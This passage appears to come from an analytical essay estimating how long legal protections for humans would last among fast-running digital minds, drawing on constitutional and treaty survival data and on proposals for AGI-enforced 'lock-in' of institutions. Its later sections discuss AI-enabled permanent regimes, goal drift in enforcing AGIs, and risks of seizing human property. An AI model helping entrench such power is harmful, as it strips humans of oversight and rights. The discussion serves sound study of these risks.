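The median wait in the bottom row is nearly 130 times as long as in the top row. The chance of getting through a year differs by much more, because a hazard compounds. At a thousandfold speed, a protection would probably last until the next calendar year at the treaty rate, but would probably be gone by next week at the constitutional rate. Caplan's invented risk comes to 0.02% a year, so his 40% is at the optimistic end of the measured range.

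Neither rate measures how often legal protections fail, which is what humans would need to know. The constitutional rate is probably too high, since a new constitution can repeat the old protections. The treaty rate is probably too low, since it leaves out quiet violations and counts many treaties that nobody has a reason to leave. It also leaves out agreements that all the parties end together, although the people a treaty protects lose as much then as when one government leaves. Schmidt gives the example of the Warsaw Pact, which its members dissolved in 1991.

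Treaties are a mixed population too. All 572 unilateral exits came from about 9% of the treaties. In the extreme case where those treaties carry all the risk and every treaty has the same number of members, a state's membership of a risky treaty would have a hazard of about 0.35% a year and, at k = 1,000, a 3% chance of lasting one calendar year. The average chance across all memberships would be 92%, although each membership's chance would be either 3% or 100%.

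### Losing a clause through repeated replacement

A protective norm is usually one clause among many, and it can outlive the constitution that contains it. At a rate of 3.85% per subjective year, a country running at k = 1,000 replaces its constitution about 38 times in a calendar year. Whether a clause survives all 38 depends on how often the drafters leave it out. If they drop it in one replacement out of ten, its chance of lasting the year is

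0.9³⁸ ≈ 2%.

If constitution-makers drop a protection one time in a hundred, the chance that it survives is 68%, and if they drop it one time in a thousand, the chance is 96%. These drop rates are assumed, because nobody has measured how often constitution-makers drop a particular kind of protection. Measuring this looks feasible, since the constitutional census project also collected the texts, and we would learn more about human security from it than from a more precise median lifespan.

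The two yardsticks would give the same rate if drafters dropped a given clause in about one of every 130 constitutional replacements. The clause would then have a hazard of 0.03% a year, the same as the lower estimate for treaty exit. A country could replace its constitution every ten calendar days on average and still keep the promise in that clause as reliably as states stay in their treaties.

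The general resemblance between texts would fade much faster. In the data of Elkins and colleagues, a replacement correlates with its predecessor at 0.53. If each new text depended only on the one before it, the correlation with the original would fall to 0.28 after two replacements and 0.04 after five. Five replacements would take about 47 days at k = 1,000. In practice drafters also draw on older texts and those of other countries, so some resemblance would remain. But a clause would survive 38 replacements only if drafters deliberately kept it or if it was so common that nobody thought of leaving it out.

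Amendments can also remove the clause. Elkins and colleagues found 1,677 amendments in 12,454 yearly observations of constitutions in force, or about one every seven years. At k = 1,000, that is about 135 per calendar year. Most amendments change very little, but if one in a hundred removed the clause, its chance of lasting a calendar year would be 26%, even if every replacement constitution preserved it. If each replacement also had a one-in-ten chance of dropping the clause, the chance would fall to about half a percent.

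Later drafters may also restore a clause. Suppose they drop it in one replacement out of ten when it is in force, and put it back in three out of ten when it is missing. In the long run, the clause would be in force 75% of the time. Each gap would last about 87 subjective years on average, or one calendar month. A month without a protected right to vote might do little lasting damage, especially if no election fell within it. A month without a rule against killing people or seizing their homes could be long enough for either to happen, and restoring the clause later would not undo the loss.

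### What eighty years would require

Bostrom and Shulman call for "ultra-stable" protections but don't say how stable. We can put a number on it by working backwards from the result humans would want. Suppose that a protection should have a 95% chance of lasting through an 80-year human life. At k = 1,000 that life spans 80,000 subjective years, so the hazard h has to satisfy

e^(−80,000h) = 0.95, which gives h ≈ 0.00000064.

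This is about 6 in 10 million per subjective year, or 60,000 times below the rate at which countries replace their constitutions.

| k | Highest acceptable hazard per subjective year | Constitutional rate is too high by a factor of | Lower treaty rate is too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 in 10,000 | 60 | (low enough) |
| 10 | 6.4 in 100,000 | 600 | 5 |
| 100 | 6.4 in 1 million | 6,000 | 47 |
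| 1,000 | 6.4 in 10 million | 60,000 | 470 |

Speed accounts for only part of the factor of 60,000. Even at k = 1, the constitutional rate is 60 times too high to meet the 95% standard, and a new constitution has less than a 5% chance of lasting 80 years. People today can live with this because most replacements keep their basic protections. At human speed, a country replaces its constitution about three times in 80 years, so a clause would meet the standard if drafters dropped it in one replacement out of 60. At k = 1,000, there would be about 3,080 replacements, and drafters could drop the clause in only one out of 60,000. A society that already protects people well for a lifetime would therefore have to lose protections at 1/k of its current rate per subjective year to protect them equally well.

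A shorter period allows a higher hazard. A 95% chance of lasting one calendar year at k = 1,000 requires a hazard of about 5 in 100,000, which is 1/750 of the constitutional rate but only 1/6 of the lower treaty rate. Institutions somewhat better than the best we have measured might therefore be able to provide a guarantee that people need for just a year or two.

Nobody could establish the longer guarantee from a track record. Ord discusses a rule of Laplace's for something that has never failed. If we start by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after n trials without a failure, the chance of m more without one is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). If each subjective year counts as a trial and m = 80,000, the chance reaches 95% only after about 1.5 million subjective years without a failure, or about 1,500 calendar years at k = 1,000. An institution on the Lindy curve would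 also have to be about 1.5 million subjective years old to offer those odds. Humans would need a reason other than its age to trust the protection, such as proof of how it works or control over the hardware that enforces it.

Backup protections help less than one might expect. Vaupel and Yashin consider a machine that runs as long as either of its two parts works, where one part has a hazard of 10% and the other 5%. The machine is very reliable at first, when both parts are probably working. Later it is likely to be running on one part, and its hazard climbs above 5% before settling back to that level. If humans relied on several norms, each sufficient alone and each with a 4% hazard, doubling the number of norms would add only about 17 subjective years of protection, which is six calendar days at k = 1,000.

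Repair makes a far greater difference. Suppose that someone restores every lost norm before the subjective year is out. Humans are then exposed only if all the norms fail in the same year, and with five independent norms the chance is

0.04⁵ ≈ 1 in 10 million,

which is comfortably below the limit. Five ordinary protections, no more durable than constitutions, would be enough. But the repairs would have to take less than nine hours of calendar time, and the norms would have to fail independently. If a single coup or war could sweep away all five at once, and one came along every thousand subjective years, the hazard would be 0.1% a year, some 1,600 times too high however quickly anyone repaired the damage from smaller failures.

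## Which causes of institutional change would speed up

All these conversions assume that the causes that end human institutions would occur k times as often among digital minds. Digital minds could argue, vote and plot k times as fast, but they couldn't build power stations or move armies that fast. Other causes, such as the deaths of the people who made a law, might disappear. Elkins and colleagues didn't sort the causes of constitutional change by whether they would speed up, so sorting them this way takes some judgement.

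### Generations that need not die

In his *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* of 6 September 1789, Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another, and he used mortality tables to work out how long a generation lasts. He took the ages at which 23,994 people had died, published by the French naturalist Buffon, and imagined a society in which the same number of people are born every year and die at those ages. Half of the people over 21 at any given time would be dead 18 years and 8 months later, which he rounded to 19 years. By then the majority that made a law would be gone, so he concluded that constitutions, and most other laws, should expire after 19 years.

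In his reply, reprinted in Jefferson's *Political Writings* (1999), Madison called the doctrine "not in all respects compatible with the course of human affairs", then restated Jefferson's argument to explain his doubts.

Jefferson's figure matches the median lifespan of constitutions by coincidence. He was proposing when laws ought to end. The deaths of voters can't explain why constitutions end, because about half of them end while most of the adults who saw them adopted are still alive.

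Generational change still matters for the constitutions that last longer, but it would work differently among minds that don't age. If nobody died, Jefferson's majority would never disappear, and his rule would set no limit on how long a constitution lasts. Deletion could instead make the population turn over quickly. If hardware owners replaced a tenth of all minds each subjective year, half of the original population would be gone in 6.6 subjective years, or about two and a half days at k = 1,000.

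Copies can outnumber a society's founders even if all the founders survive. Suppose the digital population doubles every calendar month, the rate at which Hanson expects the em economy to grow. After one month, there would be as many newcomers as founders. At k = 1,000, that month is 83 subjective years, more than four times Jefferson's 19 years. Copies need hardware, and the factories that make it work in calendar time, so this kind of turnover could be very fast for humans but rather slow for the digital minds.

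A copy also starts with the opinions of the original, so a thousand copies of the people who wrote a constitution aren't a new generation in Jefferson's sense. Copying becomes a threat when one group does it faster than the rest. If a faction with 10% of the population doubled every month while the rest of the population stayed the same size, it would have a majority in a little over three months.

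### When judges retire

Benjamin and Vanberg (2016), in *Judicial Retirements and the Staying Power of U.S. Supreme Court Decisions*, studied how turnover among justices affects the legal rules they leave behind. They examined how the federal courts of appeals treated 5,813 Supreme Court opinions between 1953 and 2012. For each opinion in each year, they counted how often these courts followed it and how often the courts criticised, questioned or limited it, for a total of 188,424 yearly observations. They then looked at how these counts changed as the justices who had joined the opinion left the Court.

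Retirements often move the Court left or right, and opinions get older as their supporters retire, so the statistical model controlled for ideological change and the opinion's age. It also controlled for the size of the opinion's majority and whether the Supreme Court had since criticised or overruled the opinion.

Opinions received more hostile treatments as the justices who supported them left. For a unanimous opinion, the expected number per year was about nine times as high once all nine justices had left as when all nine were still there. It rose about fourfold for 7–2 decisions and nearly threefold for 5–4 decisions. These increases were from a very low rate, since 83% of opinions never received a hostile treatment.

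The appeals courts also followed the opinions less often. For unanimous opinions, the expected number of times they did so fell by about 70%. Benjamin and Vanberg report a fall of about 100% for 5–4 decisions, which is hard to reconcile with their type of model. In such a model, each retirement cuts the expected number by the same proportion, so it never reaches zero. If nine retirements cut it by 70%, five should cut it by about half.

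Benjamin and Vanberg think appeals judges try to avoid reversal. A judge can't easily tell what the present justices think of an old case, but a retirement is an obvious sign that the case has lost a supporter. The Supreme Court has told lower courts to ignore such signs and follow its precedents until it overrules them.

They also cite a count showing that the Supreme Court had overruled itself only four times without a change in its membership. This is weaker evidence than it seems that new justices cause overrulings. A new justice has joined about every two years, and the overturned precedents had stood for an average of 29 years. Over that long a period, the Court's membership will almost always have changed, whatever the reason for the overruling.

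Digital judges who never retired could keep defending their decisions, and a court could consult a stored copy of the judge who wrote an opinion. But while replacing all nine judges takes about 18 years at the historical pace of appointments, a government that controlled the hardware could do it in an afternoon. Turnover on a digital court would speed up or stop depending on who had the power to delete and install its members.

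### Coups, wars, neighbours and new technology

Much of the work of a coup is planning and persuasion, which digital minds could do at full speed. They could also write the new constitution quickly. Pinochet took power in Chile in 1973, and his constitution took effect seven years later. At k = 1,000, seven subjective years pass in two and a half days. But anyone who wants to rule a digital society has to control its machines. If that means breaking into guarded buildings, the coup can go no faster than the people or robots doing it, though this limit disappears if a password is enough.

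Digital defenders of a constitution would speed up too. In Elkins and colleagues' model, a constitution survives because citizens expect one another to object to the same violation, and faster communication should make that expectation easier to form. Human citizens would be too slow to take part. If they needed a week to organise a protest, a digital president at k = 1,000 would have 19 subjective years to consolidate power.

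Some changes of leader might no longer happen. Elkins and colleagues mention that Jordan adopted a new constitution under King Abdullah's son after Abdullah was assassinated in 1951. A digital ruler with backup copies would be much harder to kill. Elections follow whatever timetable the law sets. For minds running 1,000 times faster than humans, a four-year term fixed in calendar time would last 4,000 subjective years, and digital voters would probably redefine the term in subjective time.

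War depends more on physical production. Elkins and colleagues identified 89 foreign occupations, 42 of which led to a new constitution, as in Japan in 1946 and Iraq in 2005. Occupying armies have to travel, and troops who need two weeks to reach a border would arrive after 38 subjective years at k = 1,000. Digital minds might attack each other's software much faster, but replacing destroyed hardware would still take calendar time. Natural disasters wouldn't speed up, so a flood that comes once a century would come once in 100,000 subjective years.

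Imitation could speed up by almost the full factor k, because a constitution is information. Venezuela adopted its constitution under Hugo Chávez eight years after the Colombian reform that inspired him, and at k = 1,000 that gap would shrink to three days. A message can travel to the other side of the world and back in about a fifth of a second, which minds at that speed would experience as three minutes. A new constitution in one country already slightly raises the risk that a neighbouring country will replace its own. Among digital societies, a decision to drop a protection could spread through dozens of countries before human diplomats had met to discuss it.

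Some steps in technological change would speed up more than others. Digital researchers could design and simulate inventions quickly, but they would still have to wait for many experiments and for factories to build what they designed. New technology puts pressure on a constitution by changing society so that the rules no longer fit. Elkins and colleagues argue that a rigid constitution may do well when technology changes slowly and badly when it changes fast. This pressure could eventually ease if a society discovered nearly everything there is to discover.

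### Twentieth-century constitutions

Faster communication is the nearest thing to a historical test of how speed affects institutions. In the early nineteenth century, news took weeks to cross the Atlantic. By the late nineteenth century a telegram took minutes, and later technology cut this to under a second. If faster communication makes institutions less durable, constitutions should have become shorter-lived, and their mean lifespan did fall, from 21 years up to the First World War to 12 years since.

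Elkins and colleagues warn against concluding from the two means alone that lifespans are getting steadily shorter, because countries' risk factors also changed between the periods. Their adjusted hazard ratio of 1.72 for constitutions adopted since 1945 is better evidence that lifespans have shortened. The ratio for constitutions adopted between 1919 and 1944 is 1.25, which is close enough to 1 that the difference could be due to chance.

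A plausible alternative explanation is that many post-war constitutions belonged to new and unstable states. Decolonisation created dozens of countries, and some of their first constitutions might have failed early even if news had still travelled slowly. The model adjusts for a country's age, ethnic divisions and energy use (a stand-in for wealth), but not for its region or colonial history, so it can only partly separate the effect of the period from the effect of the new states.

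Jones followed the same countries through both periods in parts of the world, which removes the new states from the comparison, and mostly found that constitutions lasted longer after 1945. France's 13 pre-war constitutions lasted about 12 years on average, while its two post-war ones have averaged 39.5 years. In Spain the mean rose from 12 years to 29. None of the 25 countries in his Western group has adopted a new constitution this century.

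For Latin America and the Caribbean, he gives a mean of 17.9 years for pre-war constitutions, 30.8 for post-war ones and 15.2 for all of them together. An overall mean can't be lower than the means of both its parts, so he seems to have averaged country means for each period but individual constitutions for the whole region. For the 19 countries where he tabulates both periods, the average of the countries' pre-war means is 17.7 years, close to his 17.9. Counting each constitution once instead gives a mean of about 12.4 years before the war and 16.5 after it.

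The increase is therefore much smaller than his figures suggest. It should grow, because post-war constitutions still in force count only at their present age. The post-war mean is higher in 14 of the 19 countries. Argentina is one of the five exceptions, and its mean fell from 37.5 years to about 15.

Jones left out Africa, Asia and Eastern Europe, where most of the new states are, and didn't test whether those states explain the worldwide decline. His results fit that explanation better than a general effect of faster communication, which should have reached France and Spain too. But both countries also became richer and more democratic, which could have hidden a modest effect.

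Even if faster communication did cause the whole rise in the hazard, the rise wouldn't tell us what happens at k = 1,000. People in 1990 thought no faster than people in 1850, so k was 1 throughout. We would also have to say how much politics had sped up, and the answer determines the result. Suppose that the hazard is proportional to some power of speed. If we use the speed of messages and say it rose a millionfold, a hazard ratio of 1.72 implies that a thousandfold speed-up raises the hazard by only 31%:

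1,000^(ln 1.72 / ln 1,000,000) ≈ 1.31.

If political life instead only doubled in speed, the same ratio implies a 220-fold rise, while rescaling assumes a thousandfold one. We can't tell from two periods of history which figure is right, or whether the relationship is a power law at all.

### When only some causes speed up

We can still calculate what happens if some causes of change run at digital speed and others at human speed. Let f be the share of the historical hazard that comes from causes which speed up by the factor k. If any one cause is enough to end a constitution, the hazards add, and a constant hazard with an 18-year median gives

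median in calendar years = 18 / (1 − f + fk).

| Share of the hazard that speeds up (f) | Median lifespan at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18 years |
| 0.1% | 9 years |
| 1% | 1.6 years |
| 10% | 65 days |
| 100% | under 7 days |

Even at f = 0.1%, the fast causes account for half of the total hazard. The census of constitutions records 600 endings, so f would exceed 0.1% if even one of them was of a kind that digital minds could repeat at full speed. Nobody has classified the endings this way, but it's hard to believe that none would qualify, since many began with a president who objected to a term limit.

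Whether the remaining causes stay slow or vanish also makes little difference. If 10% of the hazard speeds up, the median lifespan is 65 days if the other 90% stays slow and 66 days if it disappears. Eliminating death and war would therefore barely help a constitution that was still exposed to fast political disputes.

The calculation changes if ending an institution takes several steps and some of them are slow. Suppose that one cycle of constitutional change takes 18 years, of which 90% is argument and 10% is physical work that nobody can hurry. At k = 1,000 the cycle takes

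18 × (0.1 + 0.9/1,000) ≈ 1.8 years.

This is an example of Amdahl's law from computer science, which says that speeding up part of a job can't make the whole job take less time than the part that stays slow. By contrast, when the fast 90% is made up of separate causes, the median is about a week. So the danger depends less on how many causes speed up than on whether any of them can end a protection without waiting for something slow.

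This suggests protecting humans by making a slow step unavoidable. A constitution could require a human referendum, which would take weeks or months, before anyone changes certain clauses. But a digital government could skip the referendum by replacing the constitution, as governments have often done when amendment was difficult. The slow step has to be something the government can't bypass, such as hardware that can't run a new legal order until humans physically unlock it.

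### Institutions that might not change

In each case discussed so far, at least one fast cause of change has remained. Shulman, who wrote the warning about repeated upheavals with Bostrom, also wrote *AGI and Lock-in* with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel. They argue that digital societies could remove nearly all such causes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do practically any intellectual work a person can. The three call a feature of society *locked in* at a given time if its long-term outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards.

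The philosopher William MacAskill explains their proposal in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose one country or alliance dominates the world and wants to keep a constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to make enforcing it its goal. It then gives the AGI the power to enforce it, either by letting the AGI run the country or by building every military and police AI to obey the constitution and stop anyone from building disloyal ones.

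The rulers store copies of the AGI at several sites, so that no single accident can destroy it. If ten sites each had an independent 1% chance of destruction in a year, and the rulers replaced lost copies annually, the chance of losing all ten in a given year would be 1 in 10²⁰. The AGI's successors may drift from its original goals as they learn, so the rulers periodically reload an original copy to check them. MacAskill compares this to having Madison and Alexander Hamilton available to interpret the American constitution, instead of judges born two centuries later.

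Two countries could do something similar with a treaty. Each would have to verify that the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty, which requires a way to read an AI's goals from its internal structure. MacAskill thinks this would be possible in principle, given future advances.

MacAskill adds reasons to expect the usual causes of change to weaken even without such an AGI. Leaders could live indefinitely or hand power to copies of themselves. A government could design new minds to approve of it, so it wouldn't need to watch them. People could alter their own minds so that they never lost faith in a religion or a party. A single world power would have no foreign rivals. If defence became much easier than attack, several powers could coexist without conquering each other. Once a society had made every possible discovery, new technology would stop disrupting its institutions.

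This is a deeper challenge to rescaling than the distinction between fast and slow causes. MacAskill compares turbulent history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably but still comes to rest. Historical frequencies come from societies whose rulers died, couldn't choose their successors' values and often lost wars. They may be a poor guide to a society in which none of this is true.

A regime can also start with an imperfect system and extend its hold on power in stages. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a government that can secure its power for ten years uses that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. Thirteen such stages cover about 80,000 years, which is how many subjective years pass in an 80-year human life at k = 1,000. MacAskill doesn't estimate how likely each stage is to fail, but if each had a 10% chance of failing, the regime would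 have about a 25% chance of getting through all thirteen.

If the chance of failure instead starts at 10% and halves at every stage, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. Humans might want a protection to have a 95% chance, which, with the same halving, would require a risk of only about 2.5% in the first ten years. By comparison, a constitution at the historical rate has about a 32% chance of ending in its first ten years.

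### How the argument could fail

The proposal depends on building an AGI that reliably has the intended goal. Storing more copies guards against fires and sabotage, but every copy would contain any mistake in the original design. The AGI would also have to judge situations that its makers never foresaw. At k = 1,000, a society would have a thousand subjective years in each calendar year to invent new kinds of minds, property and harm. An AGI that knew nothing about these might make absurd rulings, but learning about them might cause it to drift from its intended goal.

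MacAskill isn't confident that the necessary events will happen, but he thinks it fairly likely that some will have lasting effects. He estimates that the variance in how good the future might be will fall by about a third this century. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest points of his own series on transformative AI and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

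Another objection concerns distance. A commenter on MacAskill's LessWrong post *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* accepts that one culture could stay dominant within a star system, but argues that settlements around different stars couldn't communicate often enough to stay alike. Each settlement could carry its own copy of the enforcing AGI, which would reduce the need for contact. For fast-running minds, shorter distances are a problem too. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, which would feel like 2 to 15 days to minds running at k = 1,000.

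These objections make permanent lock-in uncertain, but they don't show that AGI-enforced institutions would fail at the historical rates. Such an institution could be far from permanent and still outlast every constitution in the census. There is no record of such institutions from which to estimate how often they would fail.

Even a very stable institution might not protect humans, because an AGI could enforce a constitution that gives humans no rights as faithfully as one that guarantees their safety. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind and filled the government, police and army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, that regime could have lasted indefinitely.

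Lock-in could remove a reason to treat humans well. Hanson hopes that ems would respect human property because seizing it might damage institutions that ems also rely on. If an AGI could guarantee that only humans would lose their property, ems would have less to fear from a seizure.

The timing of lock-in also affects which rules are preserved. At k = 1,000, half of new constitutions would end within a week if the measured constitutional rate applied. If building a trustworthy enforcer took a calendar year, the enforcer would probably preserve a later constitution, not the one that humans had negotiated. In the earlier example, drafters sometimes drop a protective clause and sometimes restore it, so it is in force 75% of the time. If lock-in came at a random moment, there would be a 25% chance that the clause would be permanently missing.
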